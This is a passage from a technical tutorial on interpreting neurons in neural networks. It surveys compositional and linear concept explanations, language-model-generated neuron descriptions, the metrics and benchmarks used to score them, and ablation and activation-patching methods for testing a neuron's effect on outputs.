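One way to get around a limited vocabulary is to combine its concepts. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) search for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They use a beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept in every allowed way, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

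One formula they found was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The counts below are invented, but they show how such a formula can beat a single word. Suppose the neuron is on in 30 image regions:

| Formula | Regions covered | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 100 | 20 | 0.18 |
| water OR river | 120 | 28 | 0.23 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 50 | 25 | 0.45 |

Adding "river" picks up regions that "water" missed. Excluding blue loses three correct regions but gets rid of 67 wrong ones.

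Mu and Andreas tested this on the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. Some improvement was inevitable, since the search can always keep a shorter formula, but individual cases suggest the gain is real. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 by adding baseball fields, tennis courts and other places to play, while excluding football fields. The neuron detects sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was a bad label.

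A person still has to work out what the terms in a formula have in common. In "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all three objects have vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination. The other 31% of neurons fired for at least some unrelated things.

The method also works for text if a program can label the concepts, such as words or parts of speech. Mu and Andreas applied it to a model that decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Several neurons fired when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't, and pushed the model towards "contradiction". This is a poor way to detect a contradiction, and the method is useful for finding such flaws. In this model, the better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the model tended to be when that neuron was active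 (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene classifier, a better fit tended to go with higher accuracy (0.31). A close fit is therefore not evidence that a neuron is doing something sensible.

### Predicting how strongly the neuron fires

On/off masks discard the size of the activation, and with a threshold of 0.5% they ignore nearly all of its range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this matters. They took ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and set its neurons to zero one at a time, recording how accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they excited the neuron:

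| Strongest inputs included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The neuron has more effect on the average strong input than on the average weak one, but strong inputs are so rare that they account for little of its total effect. A label derived from the top 100 photographs may describe them correctly and still leave out over 98% of the neuron's effect.

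Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁·P(concept 1) + w₂·P(concept 2) + …

Each P is the probability that the concept is present in the image. It comes from human labels where they exist, and otherwise from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. A program fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all the training photographs, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A second search then builds the explanation one concept at a time. At each step, it tries the ten concepts with the largest weights among those not yet added, and adds the one that improves the prediction most. It stops when it has ten concepts or the improvement becomes too small.

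The explanation for one ResNet-50 neuron begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If a photograph has a 90% chance of containing skis, a 10% chance of containing a snowmobile and no sled, these terms predict an activation of 2.6. The neuron also fires for dog-like animals, but more weakly, so methods that looked only at the strongest activations found the snow-related concepts but missed the animals.

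Each explanation takes about four seconds to produce, after half an hour of preparation. The explanations predict activations on new photographs better than the older labels do. For ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng that needs no labelled images. But a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The method also ignores where in the image a concept appears, which makes it a poor choice for early layers.

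### Asking a language model

All these methods need a list of concepts, and nobody has a good list for everything that might matter in text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did without one by having GPT-4 write the explanations. Their procedure is a loop of explaining, simulating and comparing:

1. GPT-4 reads the five passages that excite the neuron most, with an activation from 0 to 10 beside each token, and writes a short explanation.
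2. GPT-4 then gets the explanation and some new passages, without the activations, and predicts the activation of each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's actual activations and gives the explanation a score. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a typical explanation, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

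Bills and colleagues ran this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, but most of the explanations were bad. The average score was 0.151. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. GPT-4 also did worse than people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly and found high error rates even in the most confident ones.

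Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, kept the loop but replaced the prompted GPT-4 with smaller models trained for each role. They generated many candidate explanations per neuron, scored them with a trained simulator, and used the highest-scoring ones to train a better explainer. They also replaced the columns of numbers with highlights on the tokens that activated the neuron, which improved scores.

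Generating many candidate explanations helps because their quality varies widely. For one neuron, the vague candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

Choi and colleagues used this method to label both the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, at a cost of about $0.046 per neuron, or $21,000 in total. On a sample of 100 neurons, their explanations scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. With a simulator that they hadn't trained for the task, both scores were much lower, but their explanations still scored higher than the expert's (0.38 to 0.34). Most of the test passages came from the top of the activation range, though, so these explanations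 have the same weakness that Oikarinen and Weng identified.

Explanations have also become cheaper. EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. These features came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations using a few features at a time from a large learned set. Cost matters even more for features than for neurons because there are many more features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the features in one public collection for two small Gemma 2 models would need tens of millions of explanations.

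### Explainers in 2026

By 2026, an inexpensive general-purpose model was enough for routine labelling. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give GPT-5 mini five passages that activate a feature, along with the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. The model describes each feature and then sorts the descriptions into groups, such as everything related to Texas. Describing and grouping about 585 features costs around $0.60. When Gemma 2 had to name the capital of the state or country containing a given city, this procedure found a group for that state or country in 97 of 100 cases. It did worse on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to capture known structure.

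Including the output tokens fixes a gap in the original loop. One neuron in GPT-2 fires most strongly on words that come just before "an". Someone looking for what those words have in common may find nothing, but a list of the tokens the neuron promotes would include "an". *ADAG* (2026) goes further by using two prompts, one to explain what activates a neuron and another to explain which continuations it contributes to.

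Other systems revise their explanations after testing them. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's first description into separate conditions, groups similar ones, and rewrites each group's explanation for up to five rounds, using its score as feedback. Average scores across three language models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, which was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than without the rewriting. The average neuron got between two and six explanations, but they weren't always distinct. One neuron's three explanations were the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world, which largely covers the other two.

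For image classifiers, Ji and colleagues test each label on new pictures. They group a neuron's strongest images, find candidate labels for each group, have an image generator draw each label, and count how many of the drawings strongly excite the neuron. For one neuron, 98% of the drawings of "curly dense coat" did so, compared with only 26% for "small round beards". On ResNet-50 their labels averaged 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, but they calculated the 86% after discarding labels that did worse than average. Without that step their average was 73%, which is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58% and still clearly better.

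These explainers are hard to rank because their developers score them on different neurons and data. Newer models also don't necessarily write better labels. For one unit in GPT-2 Small, the public database Neuronpedia lists an explanation by GPT-4 Turbo, "words that indicate personal names or locations", and one by GPT-5 about a particular basketball player and repeated numerals. Neither explanation has a score, so readers have no good reason to trust either.

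One recent method explains a language model's activations together rather than neuron by neuron. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the activations in words and another to rebuild them from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the better the score (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). The description covers the model's state at one point in a text, so it doesn't explain what any particular neuron responds to in general.

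Rikiya Takehi and colleagues gave language models weights written out as text and found that frontier models, especially GPT-6 Astra, could interpret and modify them. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got one of their examples to work with a much smaller model. This approach could help explain how the weights produce the firing, which the other methods skip. But the digit network's 333,000 weights might take a million tokens to write out, so the approach seems most promising for very small networks.

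### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on the data, the available labels and the number of neurons:

| Situation | Where to start | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Images with pixel-level labels | Network Dissection, then formulas | Cheap once the labels exist |
| Ordinary photographs without such labels | Linear explanations with SigLIP | 4 seconds per neuron |
| Text, up to about a hundred neurons | A language model, checked by a person | 5 cents and a few minutes per neuron |
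| Text, a whole model | A language model alone | 5 cents per neuron, or less |

Looking at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly is always worthwhile, at least for a sample of neurons, because it is the quickest way to notice a silly automatic label. If a neuron's weaker activations matter, the examples should come from its whole activation range. Labelling only the neurons that matter also saves money. At Transluce's rate, labelling the hundred or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement would cost about $5, which leaves plenty of money for testing the labels.

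Neurons are harder to label in networks trained on unusual images, because image generators and models such as SigLIP learn mostly from ordinary pictures and captions. When Ji and colleagues switched from a classifier of everyday scenes to one trained on satellite images, the success rate of CLIP-Dissect's labels fell from 57% to 43%, and the rate for their own method fell from 84% to 75%. For medical scans, it may be worth paying experts to label the relevant concepts.

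Explanations for the digit network's neurons are hard to automate, because no standard dataset has labels for the loops and strokes that the neurons might detect. But the network has only 454 hidden neurons, so at 3.6 minutes each, one person could describe them all in about 27 hours.

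## Checking that the explanation predicts the firing

An explanation of what makes a neuron fire predicts when it will fire. If the explanation is "dogs", the neuron should fire on photographs of dogs and on no others. Anyone with the photographs and the activations can check this. Existing labels, human raters or a language model can identify which photographs show dogs. The tester then scores how well those photographs match the ones the neuron fires on, but several popular scoring methods rate bad explanations highly.

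### Scoring a description

The simplest scores treat both the neuron's firing and the description's fit as yes or no for each input.

- Precision: of the inputs that fit the description, the share that make the neuron fire.
- Recall: of the inputs that make the neuron fire, the share that fit the description.
- F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.
- Intersection over union (IoU): overlap divided by total, as in Network Dissection, but counting inputs instead of pixels.
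- Accuracy: the share of all inputs on which the description and the neuron agree.
- Balanced accuracy: the average of the accuracy on firing inputs and the accuracy on silent inputs.

Suppose a neuron fires on 200 of 10,000 photographs, 100 of dogs and 100 of cats, and the correct description is "pet". "Dog" fits 100 photographs, and the neuron fires on all of them. "Animal" fits 1,000 photographs, including all 200 that make the neuron fire.

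| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pet" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| "Dog" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 99% | 75% |
| "Animal" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 92% | 96% |
| One that never fits | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 50% |

Precision alone can't separate "dog" from "pet", and recall alone can't separate "animal" from "pet". Accuracy is worse because the neuron rarely fires, so a description that never fits anything beats "animal" by six points. Balanced accuracy fixes that problem but puts "animal" far above "dog". F1 and IoU both put "pet" first and score the other descriptions much lower. They always rank descriptions in the same order, so it doesn't matter much which one a tester picks.

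All these scores need a threshold above which the neuron counts as firing. Correlation doesn't. It compares the real activations, a, with simulated ones, s, which are what a person or a model expects after reading only the description:

r = average of (a − mean of a) × (s − mean of s), divided by (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of s)

Doubling every simulated activation leaves r unchanged, so only the pattern has to be right.

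The dog neuron from earlier had an activation of 0.95 for a dog on a lead, 0.73 for a dog off the lead, 0.73 for a wolf, 0.50 for a fur coat and 0.01 for a cat. The explanation "dogs" predicts activations of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones. Someone who reads "furry animals with snouts, especially on leads" might predict 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0, which raises the correlation to 0.88. But if the test contained only dogs on leads and cats, both explanations would score 1.

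### Sanity checks for the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores by deliberately making good explanations worse, which should lower a sound score. Each test starts with the concept that fits a neuron best. The missing labels test deletes the concept's label from a random half of the inputs that have it. The extra labels test adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. This has to hold for real neurons in vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

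The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell:

| Score | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |

Only two other scores passed: cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds.

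Most of the failures come from neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on 200 of 10,000 inputs, doubling the labels lowers the balanced accuracy of a perfect description from 100% to 99%. If it fires on only 10, the drop is 0.05 percentage points, too small to count. F1 falls to 0.67 in both cases. Many neurons, and even more learned features, fire rarely, so this problem affects real evaluations.

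For Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues asked raters whether a label described the images that most excite a neuron. This measures only recall, so the broader label "animal" would score as well as "pet". Ji and colleagues' success rates for generated images have the opposite problem because they are a form of precision. Their 98% for "curly dense coat" is good evidence that curly coats excite that neuron, but it doesn't show how much else does.

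Oikarinen and colleagues call their tests necessary but not sufficient, so they also compared the scores on neurons with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for a class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct explanations above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for F1 and IoU, 0.72 for accuracy and 0.67 for recall. Correlation is probably the best single choice, although hidden neurons may behave differently from those in the final layer.

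### The choice of test inputs

Even a good score can mislead if the inputs are badly chosen. Suppose a tester picks 100 photographs that fire the pet neuron and 100 that don't. "Animal" fits all 100 firing photographs and only about eight of the silent ones, so its precision appears to be 0.93, but over all 10,000 photographs it is 0.2. The tester can correct this by counting each firing photograph twice and each silent one 98 times, to match their numbers in the full collection, which brings the precision back to 0.2.

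Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, calculated each correlation from the passages that activated the neuron most strongly plus random passages. They did not weight the passages to correct for this lopsided sample. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs in a similar way, correlation failed the extra labels test, because the score fell for only 60% of real neurons.

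In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of GPT-4's explanations with scores of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such explanations, more than OpenAI's summary did. For each one in the sample, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that fired the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation.

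Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. The neurons did not fire for 36% of the words that fit their explanations, and half of the tokens that did fire them didn't fit. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "years, specifically four-digit years", fired for 1959 but not for 2003.

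These were supposedly the best explanations, from the top 0.6% of neurons. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, so an explanation that was right only about strong activations would lose recall. But that doesn't explain why the neuron didn't fire for Thursday. Within this group, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

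Huang and colleagues give an example of how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's simulation is wrong only on passages that contain "2001". If the five passages that activate the neuron most strongly don't contain "2001", the test catches the error only when one of the five random passages does. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, this happens about 0.5% of the time. A tester who deliberately includes "2001" finds the mistake at once.

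### When the label depends on the dataset or the threshold

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. In a dataset of Quora questions, these were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were descriptions of historical events that began with dates. In novels, they described someone pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have found a label that seemed clear and consistent but was wrong.

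The researchers then checked whether this was unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the sentences that most activated a neuron, those that most activated a random direction (a random weighted sum of all the neurons), or random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

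Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the most extreme sentences differ between datasets. A pattern shared by the top ten is therefore weak evidence that the neuron detects that pattern.

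The result doesn't show that neurons in general are no better than random directions, because the "neurons" Bolukbasi and colleagues studied are the 768 entries of BERT's final output for a sentence, which are more like entries of the residual stream than like MLP neurons. Bau and colleagues found a big difference between neurons and random directions in an image classifier, where rotating a layer destroyed most of the matches with concepts. In either case, a label should still hold on a different dataset.

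Labels also depend on where the tester sets the threshold. Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range. In the image classifier ResNet-18, neuron 455 responded to streets in every range, with increasingly specific settings as the activation rose, so a single label could describe it reasonably well. Neuron 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks, depending on the range.

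La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% fired for unrelated things somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas had found the equivalent figure to be 31% at the top of the range. Both figures depend on human judgement about what counts as related, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

Weak activations often don't seem to mean anything. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons got formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks got the same kinds of formula, which the search produces when there is nothing to find. Yet the labels in this range had an average IoU of 0.27, compared with 0.09 in the highest range, because larger masks overlap more by chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover half of all pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.33, while two that each cover 0.5% have one of about 0.0025. An IoU therefore means little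 without a random label's IoU for comparison.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can be given a separate description for each. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) generates several descriptions per neuron and scores each against the neuron's activations. For one MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

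### Asking people to predict the firing

People can also be tested without any written description. Judy Borowski and colleagues developed a task for this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). A participant sees some images that activate a unit very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then says which of two new photographs activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), this study and a follow-up both found that natural photographs helped people more than synthetic images did.

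For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the task on 767 units in nine image models and collected about 76,000 usable answers. People were right roughly 80% of the time when the examples were natural photographs. Newer and larger models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest in the study (also called InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors).

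But the 80% came from the easiest version, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating ones available. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried photographs from slightly less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile. Performance dropped sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. The units that people understood well in the easy version often weren't the ones they understood best in the harder one. As with the dog label, people had learned what the top of the range looked like and not much more.

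In an earlier, more demanding experiment, people had to predict which of two positions for a square covering part of a photograph would change the unit's activation more. This tests whether they know what in the image causes the firing. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that synthetic images helped more than simple alternatives.

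The most informative human test of written descriptions so far is in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Online raters marked which images fit a description, and the researchers calculated the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations over their whole range. Having three people rate every image in the collection would have cost about $600 per description, so the researchers showed raters 90 images, chosen mostly for exciting the neuron and for having a high SigLIP score for the description. They then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven selection.

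The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when a concept is rare. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, raters with that error rate would correctly mark 87 images and wrongly mark 1,287. The researchers therefore combined each pair of ratings with SigLIP's prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present. These measures reduced the cost to $0.72 per description.

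They compared five methods on 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, cut down to one concept per neuron, did best, with average correlations between 0.15 and 0.24 depending on the classifier and on how the researchers combined the ratings. CLIP-Dissect came second. Two methods that use large language models averaged only about 0.12, perhaps because they describe only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. The ranking needs some caution because Oikarinen and Weng developed the top two methods, and only linear explanations were fitted to the whole activation range, which is what the test measures. The low scores matter more than the ranking. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation, so even allowing for rater error, one-concept labels for ordinary neurons predict very little.

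### Automated benchmarks

Language models are cheaper raters than people, and most recent benchmarks use them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) has GPT-4o mini describe a neuron from its strongest contexts, then use the description to sort 20 new examples into ten active and ten silent ones. On 100 random neurons, descriptions were right for 57% to 67% of examples for ordinary dense transformers and 87% for a transformer designed for sparse activity. Guessing gives 50%. The random choice of neurons and the use of new examples are strengths of the benchmark. But because it uses equal numbers of active and silent examples, it measures balanced accuracy, so an overly broad description could still score well.

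*FADE* (2025) evaluates a description with four scores instead of one, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the same four. Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes to fit the description activate the unit more than random texts do. For responsiveness and purity, a model rates how well existing texts fit the description. Purity measures how well these ratings separate the texts that activate the unit from the rest. Faithfulness concerns the unit's effect on the output. Reporting several scores makes it easier to see how a description is wrong.

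The way a test is built can also affect its scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for features of GPT-2 Small, the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that counted the marks and ignored the description reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 84% for the language models that read the description. This rule was given the number of marks an inactive passage gets, but a similar rule without that information still reached 91%.

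The language models probably weren't relying much on the marks, since one model's score barely changed when Chen removed the cue and retested it. But a score of 84% is hard to take as evidence for a description when a rule that doesn't use the description scores higher.

Chen found a related problem with GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. On 400 of these neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activations. Predicting 1 for every token in the five strongest passages, and 0 everywhere else, gave 0.23. The comparison is unfair because GPT-4 didn't have this information about the passages, but it shows that a description can score fairly well by picking out the right passages without identifying which tokens matter. Chen recommends separately reporting the part of the correlation that comes from within passages.

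A simple control can show that a scorer uses the description at all. Chen had another model, Jev, simulate the same 400 neurons, first with the right explanations and then with explanations shuffled between neurons. The average correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.02.

Scores may also not be repeatable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in two language models while changing the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or their wording. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did, although researchers often use the scores to compare types of autoencoder. When only the random choice of examples changed, the correlation scores showed no stable differences between features. The ten best features in one run were hardly more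 likely than chance to be among the ten best in the next, even though average scores looked stable. Researchers score neurons in much the same way as these features, so a single neuron's score from ten or twenty examples deserves little trust.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. A high-scoring description can therefore accurately predict when a unit fires without revealing anything the network has learned.

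### A protocol

1. Use new inputs. Fix the description, the score, the firing threshold and the pass mark first, then test on inputs that played no part in writing the description. For text, use at least two different collections, because BERT's neuron 221 would have passed on any one of them.

2. Sample the whole activation range. Divide the range into about ten bands, draw inputs from each, and weight them by how many inputs the band contains. For gated neurons, include negative activations. Report the correlation, and also precision and recall, which show whether the description is too broad or too narrow. Then repeat with a fresh random sample. If the scores of individual neurons change a lot, the sample is too small.

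3. Add near misses. Some should fit the description but differ from the strongest inputs, such as Thursday for "days of the week" or a dog off the lead for "dogs". Others should resemble the strongest inputs without fitting, such as a wolf or a fur coat. Report these results separately, since hand-picked inputs would distort the overall score.

4. Compare with random explanations. Shuffle the descriptions between neurons and score them again. It is also worth trying the best rule that ignores the description, such as counting marks, and describing the same network with random weights. A correlation of 0.3 is good evidence if shuffled descriptions get 0.02, and poor evidence if they get 0.25.

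5. Report the share of all neurons that pass. Pick the neurons at random, and count those without a clear description as failures, since dropping them inflates the average, as it did for Ji and colleagues. If 30 of 100 random neurons pass, the share in the whole network is probably between 21% and 39%.

Testing a sample of neurons is not enough to show that every neuron has a correct explanation. Even if 100 random neurons all pass, up to about 3% of the neurons in a large network could still fail. The digit classifier is small enough that there is no good reason to test only a sample.

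## Checking what the firing does to the output

A description can predict a neuron's firing perfectly without explaining the neuron's effect on the output, because later layers may not use the firing. Suppose two hidden neurons fire equally strongly whenever a photograph contains a snout and are silent otherwise, and every neuron in the next layer gives them opposite weights, such as 1.5 and −1.5. The label "snout" correlates perfectly with both neurons, but their contributions cancel, so they don't affect the network's answer.

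To find out what the firing does, researchers have to change it. They run the network on an input, overwrite the neuron's activation, run the later layers as usual and see how the output changes.

### Four ways to change an activation

The dog neuron from earlier adds twice its activation to the network's score for "dog". Its activation is 0.73 for the dog off the lead, and its average over the five example photographs is 0.58. Here is what each intervention does on the photograph of the dog off the lead:

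| Intervention | New activation | Change in the "dog" score |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero (zero ablation) | 0 | −1.46 |
| Set it to its average (mean ablation) | 0.58 | −0.30 |
| Swap in its activation for the cat | 0.01 | −1.44 |
| Swap in its activation for the wolf | 0.73 | 0 |
| Force it on | 0.95 | +0.44 |

This is one neuron on one photograph, so "the effect of the neuron" means little unless one also says what replaced its activation.

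Zero ablation is the simplest method, and it assumes that zero means "nothing detected". That is reasonable for neurons that use ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero, because many of them are often at zero. It is less reasonable for a neuron whose activation always lies between 5 and 6. The later layers have only received values in that range from the neuron, so a zero could disrupt them for reasons unrelated to what the neuron detects.

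Mean ablation fixes the neuron at its average level. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes only the information that varies across the dataset and preserves whatever is constant. This helps isolate a narrow behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are", without damaging grammar in general. But if every photograph in the dataset showed a dog on a lead, mean ablation would leave the dog neuron's signal almost unchanged.

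The average may also be a value that the neuron never takes. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the rest, and a later neuron responds only to values above 0.6. Mean ablation sets the first neuron to 0.5, so the later neuron never responds. If we instead swap in the first neuron's activations from random inputs, the later neuron responds half the time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains more generally that mean ablation uses the average activation, while random swaps average the effects of many activations.

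Swapping uses an activation that the network really produced on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of finding where a language model deals with the location of a landmark:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite some activations with the saved ones.
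3. See whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Swapping in activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate those that deal with language. Neither test would detect a neuron that responds only to the sentence being about a landmark, because both prompts are about landmarks.

Swapping activations can also test a neuron's label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* does this for a neuron labelled "years", using the prompt "The year after Y is". If the neuron represents the year, putting its activation from the 1959 prompt into the 2003 prompt should move the answer from 2004 towards 1960.

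Forcing a neuron on shows what its firing can do. Setting the dog neuron to 0.95 on the cat photograph raises the "dog" score by 1.88. But the network might never fire the neuron in that situation, and larger changes are more likely to produce unnatural results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

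### Activations the network never meets

Any of these interventions can put the network into a state that no real input produces. If a researcher zeroes only one of the two snout neurons, their contributions no longer cancel and the output changes. The neuron then looks important, although the pair contributes nothing in normal use.

Swapping in real activations doesn't rule this out, because the combination can be new. Suppose two neurons' activations on real inputs fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first neuron's activation from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swaps can produce points outside the region that real activations fill, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes.

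They also built a small network to show how this can mislead. It has three hidden neurons and outputs "A" if any of them fires. Real A inputs fire the first or the second neuron, real B inputs fire none, and the third never fires on a real input. They then added the average difference between A and B inputs to each of the two B inputs. Both outputs changed to A, as expected if the network uses this difference to recognise A. But one of them changed only because the third neuron fired, so for that input the intervention worked through a pathway the network never normally uses.

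Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how much altered activations differ from natural ones, and repeating the test in many contexts. Some differences are harmless, for instance when the next layer's weights cancel them out.

In practice the distortion can be large. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing an activation deletes information the network needed and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this "optimal ablation" on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, it did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as random swaps and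 33% as much as mean ablation.

Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, but the gap is strikingly large. All four methods remove all the information the component carried about the input, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. A lower score after ablation is therefore fairly weak evidence that the network needed the neuron's information, at least until a less disruptive replacement gives the same result.

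### Scoring a circuit

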